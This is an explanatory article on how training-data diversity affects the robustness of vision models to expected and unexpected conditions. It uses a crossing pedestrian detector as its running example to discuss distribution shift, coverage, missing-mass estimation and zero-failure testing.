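# Training-data diversity and the robustness of vision models to expected and unexpected conditions

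## Expected and unexpected conditions, and what diversity means

A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and identifies what is in it, for example by naming an object or drawing a box around each car. Developers train the network on a large set of images that people have labelled with the right answers, then use it on unlabelled images. These new images differ from the training images because, for example, it snows, the operator buys a new camera, or fashions change. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and a model is robust to a shift if it stays accurate under it.

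The usual advice for making a model robust is to train it on diverse data. This advice is hard to assess because it doesn't specify which distribution shift the developers are worried about or what kind of diversity would help.

Suppose a city crossing has a pedestrian detector with a camera on a pole, pointed down at the road. A model draws a box around each person, and the system warns approaching vehicles when someone is on the roadway. The developers trained the model on 10,000 images, nearly all from dry days. Rain and dusk are expected conditions, because both occur regularly at the crossing. An unexpected condition arises some years later, when a lorry overturns there. The side facing up towards the camera has a large picture of a street painted on it, and the driver climbs out onto the picture. The model might box the painted figures or miss the driver.

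### What changes in a shift

Statisticians treat labelled images as draws from a probability distribution p(x, y), where x is the image and y is the correct label. A shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the images the model is used on. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of shift by which part of p(x, y) changes.

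In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the correct label for a given image, p(y | x), does not. For example, developers might train a drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly the drone at night. In a label shift, the frequency of the labels, p(y), changes, but images with a given label look the same as before. This happens when a pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians. In a concept shift, the relation between images and labels changes. If a city decides that people waiting inside a bus shelter no longer count as pedestrians, the same image now has a different correct label.

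Real shifts are rarely of only one kind. Rain changes how the crossing looks and also keeps people at home, so p(x) and p(y) change together. The kind of shift still matters to anyone buying data, because images from the new conditions may help with a covariate shift, while more images with the old labels make performance worse under a concept shift.

Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when the distribution has not shifted, because a finite training set contained few or none of them. Lorries overturn at a low and fairly steady rate, so the distribution at the crossing on the day of the accident may be exactly the one from which the developers took their 10,000 images. In that case there was no shift in the strict statistical sense. For a question about training data, though, the useful comparison is with the images in the set, and by that comparison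 the lorry is new. Sinha and colleagues also observe that "out-of-distribution", the usual term for inputs unlike the training data, has no generally agreed definition.

### Typical shifts and black-swan shifts

A system's operating domain is the stated set of conditions (place, weather, light, camera, objects) in which its developers intend it to work. A typical shift is a change to a condition that belongs to this domain and could have been listed in advance. A black-swan shift is a rare, consequential change that the designers did not list and that appears barely or not at all in their data. This is a working distinction. Neither term is standard, and the papers discussed below divide the subject differently.

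The definitions rest on three tests: how often the condition occurs, whether the developers could have listed it, and how much harm a failure causes. The tests give consistent results for rain and for the lorry, but not for many other things at the same crossing.

| Condition at the crossing | How often | Could the developers have listed it? | Harm if the detector fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain or dusk | Constantly | Yes | Severe |
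| Wheelchair user | Seldom | Yes | Severe |
| Person in bright yellow clothing | Often | Yes, but easy to overlook | Severe |
| Rider on an electric scooter, before scooters were on sale | Never, then daily | Hardly | Severe |
| Stray balloon drifting past the lens | Seldom | Hardly | Slight |
| Overturned lorry with a painted street | Perhaps once | Hardly | Severe |

The wheelchair user is a rare but listed condition. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), engineers at Bosch, use this case to illustrate data imbalance and explain why ordinary training handles it poorly. Safety engineers calculate risk as exposure times severity. Standard training minimises the average error over equally weighted images, so exposure affects the result through the number of images, but severity has no effect. If 5 of the 10,000 training images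 show wheelchair users, those images have 0.05 per cent of the weight in the average, however severe the consequences of an error. Developers can correct for this by giving the images more weight or duplicating them, but only for conditions they have thought of.

Yellow clothing is the reverse case, common in the world but rare in the training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow. Its developers had apparently not trained it in rain or near construction zones, where people wear such clothing. A team in a wetter climate might never have had the problem. The same condition can be an unlisted gap for one detector and routine for another, so the line between the two kinds of shift depends on the training set.

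Which conditions count as expected also changes over time. Abrecht and colleagues cite electric scooters as a change that nobody foresaw. Many detection datasets lack them, so a model would generally classify the riders as pedestrians. A few years later, any developer would include scooters among the expected conditions.

Listing is the hardest of the three tests to apply, because whether any event counts as listed depends on how broad an entry may be. After the accident anyone can write "overturned lorry with a painted street", and even before it a developer could have written "obstruction on the roadway" and claimed to have covered it. A reasonable rule is that an entry counts if a developer could have used it to collect relevant images. "Rain" passes, but "obstruction" does not, because it would have led developers to collect images of fallen branches and parked vans, not of a street painted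 on a lorry. Some cases will still be borderline, so the two kinds of shift are best treated as ends of a scale.

### Black swans, tails and edge cases

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) begin their list of robustness problems with black swans, which they group with tail risks and unusual events in general. Their road example is a stop sign, which may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel. Sometimes a driver should disregard the sign, because a traffic officer is holding it upside down or because it is printed on a shirt. They judged that even models trained on petabytes of driving data were not robust to such scenes at the time, and they asked for benchmarks built around "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, rather than "mild" ones.

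This usage is broader than the definition above. Hendrycks and colleagues could list their odd stop signs, so a developer could collect images of them, which makes them rare typical shifts under that definition. The black swans are the unlisted cases covered by the "and so on" at the end of the list.

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, prefers the term "edge case", which he defines as something under-represented in or missing from the training set, even if it is common in the real world. He pictures the training images as clusters of points, with one cluster for dry roads and another for wet roads. A damp road after rain falls between the two, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as either. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both. Other events belong to the distribution but are too rare to appear in the data. Severe crashes are like million-dollar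 lottery prizes in this respect, since even a million tickets will probably not include one. Koopman expects the tail of such events on the road to be heavy, meaning that each is very unlikely but together they carry a risk too large to ignore.

Some edge cases contain only familiar things. Poles, stop signs and pedestrians are in every driving dataset. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and then go, but if a construction worker is holding a loose one, the vehicle should wait until the worker turns the sign. The lorry at the crossing is partly such a case, since lorries, people and pictures of streets are each familiar.

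Koopman also holds that any mistake by an automated vehicle, equipment defects aside, shows by definition that it has met an edge case. That seems too broad, because a term defined by mistakes cannot help to predict them. It also does not distinguish between data that were missing and data that were present but from which the model failed to learn. This distinction matters when the proposed solution is more data, and Koopman warns that training on a known edge case might not fix it.

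In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) write about advanced AI systems in general and how a developer could make a structured argument that one is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. They distinguish black swans, which are rare but catastrophic failures, from distribution shifts, which are systematic differences between the conditions of evaluation and those of use. Evaluators may never see a black swan because a system in use receives far more inputs than they can test. In these terms, rain is a distribution shift, while the lorry is a black swan that involves no distribution shift.

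Distinguishing distribution shift from black swans is useful because the remedies differ. For distribution shift, Clymer and colleagues recommend widening a system's use in stages, so that a rising failure rate shows up early. For black swans, they suggest redundancy. A car maker, for example, fits independent brakes to each wheel because a cable that never snapped in testing will eventually snap in some car. The operators of the crossing might run the detector in drizzle before relying on it in a storm. That would not help with the lorry, so they might also add a radar, which does not respond to paint.

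The usual explanation for an unlisted condition, such as the lorry, is that the world changed, and for electric scooters that is correct. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because black swans also arise in an unchanging environment when people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The paper uses Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models in which an agent moves between states, takes actions and collects rewards according to fixed probabilities. One process represents the real world, and a second represents the world as people perceive it, with probabilities and rewards distorted in ways that psychologists have measured. A black swan is then a combination of state and action that people treat as impossible although it has a small positive probability, and whose reward they overestimate.

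Lee and colleagues' main theorem concerns an agent that learns inside the distorted picture. With more experience, its estimates converge on that picture rather than on the real world. The gap between the two has a lower bound, which depends on how badly the rewards are distorted, how many such events there are and how probable the least likely of them is. The work is theoretical and doesn't involve images, but the analogy to datasets is close. A team that believes the crossing contains only what is on its list, and collects more images to match the list, gets a more accurate estimate of the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues also say that the research community has no comprehensive definition of a black swan.

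### The operating domain and ISO 21448

Automotive engineers have tried to make this systematic, starting from the operating domain, which they call the "operational design domain". The commonly accepted definition, from the Society of Automotive Engineers, covers the conditions a driving automation system is specifically designed for, including limits on weather, geography and time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. For the crossing, the domain might be this junction and this camera model, in daylight or at dusk, in dry weather or rain but not snow.

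Abrecht and colleagues argue that no such statement can be complete, because it describes the world in words such as "rain" and "pedestrian", while the model receives pixels. Illumination, texture, colour and the positions of everything in view can combine in a practically infinite number of ways. A new camera also changes the pixels even if the street stays the same, so the domain statement should specify the camera.

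Data collection has the same difficulty. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, propose that developers compare the domain they have defined with the domain they have recorded, send vehicles out to fill the gaps, and repeat until the coverage is adequate. They work on trucks and trams, and they rate each layer of a street scene by how well a recording team can plan for it. Road layout is easy to plan for because a public map shows where the cobbles, narrow junctions and tram crossings are. Weather can be partly planned for using forecasts. Temporary changes to the road and the behaviour of moving objects are hard to plan for because no database contains them, so the team can only record those it happens to encounter. An overturned lorry belongs to both of these layers. Kroth and colleagues do not test whether models trained on the resulting data perform better.

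ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the international standard numbered ISO 21448, addresses the remainder. It deals with systems that work exactly as built but are still dangerous, for instance because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly or are not robust to diverse conditions. ISO notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. Faults, such as a broken sensor or a software error, are covered by an older series, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 also covers information from roadside infrastructure when that information can affect the safety of the driving function, so it applies to the example of a detector on a pole.

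The standard classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, where a hazardous scenario is one that causes hazardous behaviour. This gives four areas. According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, engineers must explicitly evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios and reduce it by modifying the function. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must show through testing, with statistical backing, that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on probability and severity. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the approach original because it explicitly addresses scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

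Typical shifts correspond roughly to the standard's known scenarios, and black-swan shifts to its unknown hazardous ones. Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the particular system, so rain at the crossing stops being hazardous once the detector can handle it. An unknown scenario is one the engineers don't know about, and it can be common, like the yellow raincoats. It becomes known as soon as somebody reports it, which is why the standard prescribes monitoring vehicles already on the road.

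*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review named after the standard's abbreviation, finds that the standard gives no method for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are, and suggests sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk instead. The standard does offer a way to search for unknown scenarios, which is to vary the parameters of a scene systematically or at random. This can find bad combinations of things that already have a parameter, such as heavy rain at dusk with a low sun. It would find the lorry only if somebody had thought to make the picture on its side a variable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard calls for engineers to experiment and revise, but still relies on the assumption that they can write complete enough specifications before deployment.

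### Four things called diversity

Diversity is even harder to define than shifts are. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their makers had presented as more diverse. Some makers meant diversity in weather, while others meant diversity in dressing styles, ethnicity, verbs or annotators' personalities. The makers explicitly justified the need for diverse data for only 52.9 per cent of the datasets. Of 21 datasets collected directly from the real world, 13 lacked information about who collected the data, where and when, so an outsider could not check a claim of variety in place or season. The review covers publications up to September 2022, and practice may have improved since.

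Zhao and colleagues also produced a taxonomy. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) condenses it to five headings: the content of the data, where the data were collected, their domain or type, the demographics of the people in them and the background of the annotators. These headings identify what varies in a dataset. The word "diversity" also has at least four uses in measuring that variation.

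The crudest measure of diversity is the number of images. Suppose the developers leave the camera running for another two weeks of dry weather and add 90,000 frames. The dataset is now ten times larger but still shows the same crossing in the same light. Zhao and colleagues found that curators often conflate scale with diversity, and Sourget and colleagues caution that a larger dataset is not always more diverse.

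Counting sources is a better way to measure diversity. Images from twenty other crossings with twenty other cameras would add new backgrounds, lenses and mounting heights, along with variations that nobody had specified. But if all the images were taken at noon in June, the training data would still lack rain and dusk.

Condition coverage is the share of listed conditions, or of their combinations, that appear in enough of the data. These two measures can differ widely. For example, three kinds of light (day, dusk, night) and three kinds of weather (dry, rain, snow) make six conditions and nine combinations. A dataset with all three kinds of weather by day, and only dry weather at dusk and at night, covers all six conditions but only five of the nine combinations. It has no images of rain at dusk, for instance. A couple of thousand well-chosen images could fill the gaps, so coverage can rise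 a great deal with little change in the size of the dataset.

The fourth use is a score on a statistic that a program computes from the images, without a list of conditions. The Vendi Score starts from a table of how similar each image is to every other and gives something like an effective number of distinct images: 1 if all are identical, and the full count if no two have anything in common. Other examples are statistics on perceptual hashes, which are short bit strings that come out alike for similar-looking images. These scores depend on what the program treats as similar. The Inception Score measures variety by the classes that a trained classifier assigns to the images. *Measuring Data* (2022) points out that it is therefore limited by the classes in ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which that classifier was trained. A rainy crossing that gets the same class as a dry one adds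 nothing to that variety. The developers could also raise some scores by adding holiday snapshots, which would not help anybody crossing the road.

For typical shifts, coverage is the most direct of the four measures because it counts the conditions that the developers expect. It cannot show whether a dataset includes black-swan conditions, because its denominator contains only the conditions that someone listed. A dataset with 100 per cent coverage may therefore contain no overturned lorries. Collecting more images and using more sources can add one by chance, and the probability depends on how rare the event is and how many images the developers collect.

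## What theory says about covering conditions with data

More varied training data should help a vision model for two reasons. First, a network usually does better on an image that resembles something in its training set, and a more varied set has examples close to more of the images the model will later be given. Second, variety changes which features are useful to learn. Koopman points out that if nobody in the training images wears a yellow raincoat, a system may learn to treat anything yellow as a road sign.

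Suppose the dry images from the crossing contain 1,000 yellow objects, all of them signs. The rule "yellow means sign" is then never wrong, so training does not discourage it. If the developers add rainy images with 200 people in yellow raincoats, the rule fails on 200 of 1,200 yellow objects, and training favours features such as shape, which work in both conditions.

The added images have to include cases where the false rule fails. Images from twenty more crossings in dry weather would add thousands of yellow signs but leave the rule intact. New images can also introduce another false rule. If the developers took all their rain images during rush hour, rain would predict a crowd, and the model might start detecting people on an empty wet road.

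### A bound on error under shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, put the idea of nearness into mathematics. They consider yes-or-no classification, such as whether a patch of an image contains a pedestrian. A domain in their sense is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for labelling them, so the crossing in dry weather is one domain and the crossing in rain is another. For any classifier of a given type, they proved that

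error in use ≤ error in the training domain + ½d + λ

where d is a distance between the two domains and λ is the best joint error.

The developers can measure the training-domain error on dry images that they kept out of training. Any two classifiers of the same type disagree on some fraction of dry images and some fraction of rainy ones. The largest difference between these fractions, over all possible pairs, is half the distance d, so ½d lies between 0 and 1. The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates on dry and rainy images that any single classifier can achieve.

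The proof compares the trained classifier with the joint classifier, the one that achieves λ. In rain, the trained classifier is wrong only where the joint classifier is also wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of the distance, their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in rain than on dry images. On dry images, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

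The joint error, λ, matters most under a concept shift. If the city changes its rule about people in bus shelters, and 4 per cent of the images get a different label as a result, no classifier can be right about those images under both rules. λ is then at least 4 per cent, however many images the developers collect. Measuring λ requires labelled images from the conditions of use. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds the same three terms in the main bounds of this kind and describes λ as impossible to estimate. Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible in their experiments. They remarked that anyone with enough labelled target data to measure it would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere.

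The bound is of little use when the distance is large. Suppose the detector is wrong about 3 per cent of dry patches and λ is 2 per cent. If ½d is 0.1, the error in rain is at most 15 per cent. If ½d is 0.9, the error is at most 95 per cent, well above the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

Large distances are probably normal for images. Developers can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell dry images from rainy ones. The fewer mistakes it makes, the greater the distance. A network can tell rain from sunshine almost perfectly, so ½d is close to 1, even though much of the difference, such as the colour of the sky, has nothing to do with finding pedestrians. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) calls these bounds loose because the distance is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers. It describes a tighter version in which one of the pair is always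 the classifier the developers trained.

The full theorem also includes an allowance for estimating the distance from a finite sample. For a simple linear classifier with 1,600 inputs and 10,000 unlabelled images from each domain, this allowance alone is about 7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, so they tested its general shape by classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. Classifiers trained on more distant kinds of product made more mistakes on reviews of clothing, as the theory suggests. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, so the bound ruled out very little, but ranking the products by distance was still informative. A large distance is a reason to collect nearer data, but it doesn't show that the model will fail, because the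 bound is only an upper limit.

The theory supports mixing sources. Suppose 30 per cent of the images at the crossing are rainy and the developers train only on dry ones. The training and working distributions then differ in at most 30 per cent of their probability, so ½d is at most 0.3. If the developers add rainy images until they make up 15 per cent of the training set, ½d is at most 0.15, and at 30 per cent it is zero. Ben-David and colleagues prove a version of the bound for several sources, which uses the distance from the conditions of use to a weighted mixture of the sources. This bound is much tighter when the mixture resembles those conditions more closely than any single source does.

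But data from elsewhere can stop being useful once developers have enough data from the conditions of use. For a linear classifier of the size above, at a typical distance, Ben-David and colleagues calculate a threshold of 3,130 labelled examples from those conditions. Beyond that number, the bound is lowest if the developers ignore the other source, even if it is infinitely large. The threshold would be different for a neural network, but the same reasoning applies, because adding more distant data doesn't remove the bias they introduce.

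The bound concerns average error, so it is a poor guide to rare, unexpected events. If an overturned lorry appears in one in a million images from the crossing, leaving it out of the training set adds at most 0.000001 to ½d, which barely changes the bound. If the developers treat the accident as a domain of its own, ½d is probably close to 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing. They also have no images of the accident from which to estimate ½d.

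### How often a condition appears in a sample

A simpler calculation shows which conditions a dataset is likely to contain. If a condition appears in a fraction p of images, one random image lacks it with probability 1 − p, and N independent images all lack it with probability (1 − p)^N. The expected number of images that show it is pN. Suppose the developers replace their first dataset with 100,000 images taken at random moments over several years.

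| Frequency of the condition | Expected images in 100,000 | Chance that none shows it | Images needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Practically 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 3,000,000 |

Random collection therefore works well for conditions that occur once in a thousand images and badly for those that occur once in a million. If developers can name a one-in-a-million condition that matters, they would do better to stage or simulate it than to wait for it. They can only wait for a condition they haven't listed. The last column shows how much data they would need to collect to get a single example, and one example may not be enough for a model to learn from.

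### Estimating the probability of the unseen

An unlisted condition can't go in that table because nobody knows its frequency. Statisticians can still estimate the combined probability of all the kinds of image that the data lack, which they call the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) defines it as the total probability of the symbols not observed in a sample. Geneticists use it to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

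The usual estimator goes back to Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by N. If the 100,000 images contain 2,000 kinds that appear only once, the estimate is 2,000 / 100,000, or 2 per cent, which means about one new image in fifty would be of a kind the dataset lacks.

This works because an image removed at random from the set stands in for the next one the camera will take. The other 99,999 images include none of its kind if it was one of the 2,000 singletons, which happens 2 per cent of the time. The argument doesn't require a list of the missing kinds or an assumption about how many there are.

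A single example is rarely enough for a network, so developers may want to count kinds with too few images as well as those with none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimation to deployed machine learning, adds a threshold for how many images are too few. The same method can estimate the combined probability of the kinds seen exactly once, which is twice the number of kinds seen twice, divided by N. If 800 kinds appear twice, that is 1,600 / 100,000, or 1.6 per cent. With the 2 per cent for unseen kinds, 3.6 per cent of future images would be of kinds for which the developers have at most one example.

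How quickly more data reduce the missing mass depends on the tail of the distribution. Koopman (2018), in a talk at a NASA workshop on autonomy, compared two hypothetical worlds in which a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring every 100 million miles. After a billion test miles, engineers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring every 100 billion miles. A billion test miles reveal only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those lengthens the interval between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

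The engineers meet about 1,000 surprises whether there are 100 kinds or 100,000, but they can tell the two cases apart by how often kinds recur. With 100 kinds, almost all of them recur, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is near zero. With 100,000 kinds, nearly all of the 1,000 surprises are of kinds seen only once, and the estimate is about 99 per cent.

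Real tails probably lie between these extremes. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) studies tails that shrink roughly as a power law, with a parameter α between 0 and 1 that is higher for heavier tails. The number of singletons then grows approximately as N^α, so the missing mass falls as N^(α−1). To halve it, the developers need four times as many images when α is 0.5 and 32 times as many when α is 0.8. At 0.8, going from 100,000 images to a million would reduce a missing mass of 2 per cent only to about 1.3 per cent.

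One advantage of heavy tails is that the estimator works well on them. If the tail has this power-law form, the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1 as the sample grows, as the 2018 paper explains. No estimator achieves this for every distribution, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014). The same difficulty arises in models where each observation can have several features at once, as when an image shows rain, dusk and a wheelchair. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) finds that every estimator fails in these models without assumptions about the features' probabilities, but that assuming a heavy tail restores the guarantee.

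Good–Turing can reveal a large population of rare kinds, but it can hardly detect a single rare kind. Suppose everything at the crossing is common except the lorry, which has a frequency of one in a million. The 100,000 images probably contain no lorry and no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is zero. The error is tiny in absolute terms, but it leaves out the lorry that causes the accident.

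### Combinations of conditions

A list of individual conditions understates how many situations there are. Suppose developers list six condition factors, such as light, weather and viewpoint, and give each five values. That makes 30 values but 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. If 100,000 images were spread evenly across these combinations, each would have about six.

Real images are spread unevenly. Suppose each factor varies independently, taking one common value 80 per cent of the time and each of its four other values 5 per cent of the time. Each value then appears in about 5,000 or more of the 100,000 images, so the coverage of listed values is 100 per cent. The images would contain only around 3,000 of the 15,625 possible combinations, so the coverage of combinations is about 19 per cent. Yet the missing 81 per cent of combinations would account for only about 1.2 per cent of future images,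 because most of them are extremely rare.

A developer could correctly quote either figure. The 1.2 per cent is more relevant to average accuracy at the crossing, but it may not be more relevant to safety, because the missing combinations have several unusual values at once, such as heavy rain at night with a dirty lens, and failures seem most likely in those conditions.

Whether the developers need all 15,625 combinations depends on how the factors interact in the model. If a network that has learned rain and dusk separately can also handle rain at dusk, covering the 30 single values may be enough. If only pairs of factors interact, the developers need to cover 375 pairs of values, and even the rarest pair would appear in about 250 of the 100,000 images. If every combination behaves differently, a large enough dataset would be too expensive. We can't tell which case is true by counting combinations,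 but experiments that withhold some of them from training can test it.

### When a test finds no failures

The formula for absent conditions also limits what a test with no failures can prove. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, it passes all N trials with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the rule of three, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/N after N trials with no failures.

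If the detector finds the pedestrian in each of 100,000 test images, its miss rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At a crossing used by 20,000 people a day, it could then miss about four people a week. To lower that bound to one in a million, the developers would need three million images without a miss.

The rule applies separately to each condition. If 50 of the test images show rain at dusk, a model with a perfect score on those 50 could still have a miss rate of about 6 per cent in that condition. If no test image shows an overturned lorry, the test gives no upper bound on the miss rate for that event.

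Engineers could in principle avoid such enormous tests by cataloguing scenarios and handling each one, which is the approach of ISO 21448. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that a heavy tail could make this approach fail too, because finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios might be too expensive, even when all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the vehicle is safe enough.

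### Where the assumptions fail

These formulas treat each image as an independent draw from the conditions of use, but consecutive video frames are not independent. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) analysed scenes taken every half second from nuPlan, a public driving dataset. Their 72,480 scenes from Boston cover about ten hours of driving at that rate, and a car waiting 30 seconds at a red light contributes 60 almost identical scenes.

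At the crossing, the developers once added 90,000 frames from two dry weeks, or one every 13 seconds. For questions about weather, those frames are closer to a single observation than to 90,000. If a lorry had overturned during those two weeks and blocked the road for an hour, it would have appeared in about 270 frames. Judging by the number of images, the dataset would seem to cover overturned lorries well, even though every frame showed the same lorry on the same afternoon.

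Repetition especially distorts the Good–Turing estimate, which depends on singletons. If every rare event appears in several consecutive frames, there are no singletons, and the estimated missing mass is zero regardless of the true value. Developers can reduce the problem by counting separate encounters or days instead of frames. Similarly, N in the rule of three should be the number of independent trials, which may be in the hundreds for a test set of 100,000 frames.

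The images must also come from the conditions in which the system will work. If the team never records in the rain, then p in the formula, the frequency of rain in the recordings, is zero, and a larger N makes no difference.

Someone must also define the kinds before counting them. If the developers of the crossing system sort images only by weather, they will have no singletons and a missing mass of zero. If they treat any difference in the pixels as a new kind, all 100,000 images will be singletons and the missing mass will be 100 per cent. The 2 per cent in the earlier example therefore depends on how the images are classified as well as on the street. *Blind-Spot Mass* treats the choice as a trade-off, because finer kinds distinguish more of what affects reliability but leave fewer examples of each.

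Braat and colleagues work with nine patterns, such as driving on a roundabout or approaching a pedestrian crossing, and with combinations that occur together. None of the nine mentions weather or light, so a dataset recorded entirely at noon could get the highest possible score. That may be reasonable for their purpose of assessing software that plans a vehicle's path from a map of its surroundings, but it would not be for assessing a vision model that relies on camera images.

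A model has not necessarily learned a condition that appears in its training data. A network can memorise its only picture of an overturned lorry and fail on the next one. Braat and colleagues try to allow for difficulty by defining competence as coverage × (1 − complexity). Coverage rises with the number of examples until that number reaches a chosen target, after which coverage stays at 1. Complexity depends on factors such as the number and speed of nearby road users. If the target is 100 examples, a scene with 80 examples and a complexity of 0.5 has a competence of 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

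Braat and colleagues explain the formula by saying that complex scenes need more examples, but the formula doesn't quite express this. Because coverage cannot exceed 1, a scene with a complexity of 0.5 never scores above 0.5, even with a million examples. A higher target for complex scenes would fit the explanation better. They do report that the score correlates with the performance of a trained planner, a kind of check that a bare count of examples lacks.

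### States that designers treat as impossible

All the calculations so far concern data that a team might collect. In *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, Jin and Lee (2025) argue that some failures persist regardless of data, because designers dismiss certain events as impossible. "Antifragile" is Nassim Taleb's word for things that improve when exposed to shocks. The argument builds on the model of Lee and colleagues, in which people choose actions using a distorted picture of the world.

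Jin and Lee define a robustness gap as the real value of the best possible policy minus the real value of the policy that looks best in the distorted picture. Suppose the city can run the crossing with the camera alone or add a radar, and rates each option out of 100. The camera alone looks worth 90 but is really worth 60, because the city hasn't considered that a lorry might have a street painted on it. The camera with radar looks worth 85, because it costs more, but is really worth 82. The city chooses the camera alone, so the robustness gap is 22 points.

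Their corollary generalizes the example. If people misjudge the chosen policy by at least c, misjudge the truly best policy by at most ε, and think the chosen one better by at most δ, then the gap is at least c − (δ + ε). In the example, this is 30 − (5 + 3) = 22. Jin and Lee conclude that no amount of fine-tuning on already-known data will close the gap while the dangerous states "remain systematically discounted as 'impossible.'"

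The inequality is sound, but its premises contain most of the conclusion. The condition on c already states that people have seriously misjudged the policy they chose, and Lee and colleagues' definition of a black swan also includes such a misjudgement. The result is therefore that designers who ignore a real danger, and choose accordingly, will do worse than they could have. This is a good reason to keep questioning the list of conditions, but it doesn't show how often designers make such mistakes.

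Jin and Lee go further and call black swans inevitable in complex systems. They rely on a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a distorted picture that leads to a catastrophic choice. Constructing such a picture doesn't show that real designers hold it. The original theorem by Lee and colleagues is weaker: for three states and two steps, there is some environment in which distorted probabilities change the best policy, but the change need not be catastrophic.

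The same work proves that there is no gap when an agent makes only one decision. A detector that processes each image separately arguably makes only one decision, yet it can still miss the driver on the painted street. It fails because it never learned from such images, not because it chose a plan using distorted values. The theory applies better to the developers than to the network, since they make a series of decisions about what to collect, when to stop and where to install the system.

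Jin and Lee also argue from the disagreement among AI researchers about extreme risks. They reason that at least one side must be wrong, so part of the field underestimates the dangers and the gap is permanent. But the mistaken side might be the one that overestimates the dangers, which would cause other problems but would not produce a black swan.

Jin and Lee propose continually revising the picture through deliberate stress tests, monitoring after deployment and regular updates. They call a system antifragile if its average gap shrinks over time. *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) had proposed a stricter definition, under which a system's losses must grow more slowly than the volatility of its environment. Jin discusses existing proofs that no method can achieve this when changes are completely unpredictable. The proofs would not apply if the world were assumed to change smoothly,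 but he notes that this assumption could also rule out the surprises the theory is meant to address. Jin and Lee accept that perfect avoidance is unrealistic and aim for a smaller gap.

For training data, the argument is strongest against collecting only the conditions on the list. Unselected recordings can reveal an unlisted danger, because the camera films whatever happens. The sampling table gives the odds of capturing one, and someone would then have to notice one lorry among 100,000 images.

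## Experiments that vary the training conditions

To find out how a network handles conditions such as rain at dusk, researchers train copies of it on image sets that differ in one planned way, then test every copy on the same new images. If the sets are the same size and differ only in the conditions they show, any difference in accuracy larger than chance would produce comes from those conditions. The effect of each condition is harder to isolate with ordinary footage, because several conditions usually change together.

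Experiments that vary the training conditions provide the best evidence about cause and effect for the specific conditions they vary, but no direct evidence about conditions that nobody thought to vary. They are informative about unforeseen shifts only if robustness to one condition carries over to others, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### Unseen combinations of object and viewpoint

*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) examines whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which recognise images by detecting local patterns, can identify both an object and its viewpoint when that combination was missing from training. For example, a network might be trained on images of a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, then tested on whether it can recognise a Thunderbird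 from the side and identify the image as a side view.

One of Madan and colleagues' datasets contained 15,000 realistic computer-generated street scenes, with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, for a total of 25 combinations. They set aside five combinations for testing, chosen so that each car model and each angle range appeared exactly once. They then trained networks on different numbers of the remaining combinations. The total number of training images stayed the same, so a set with more combinations had fewer images of each.

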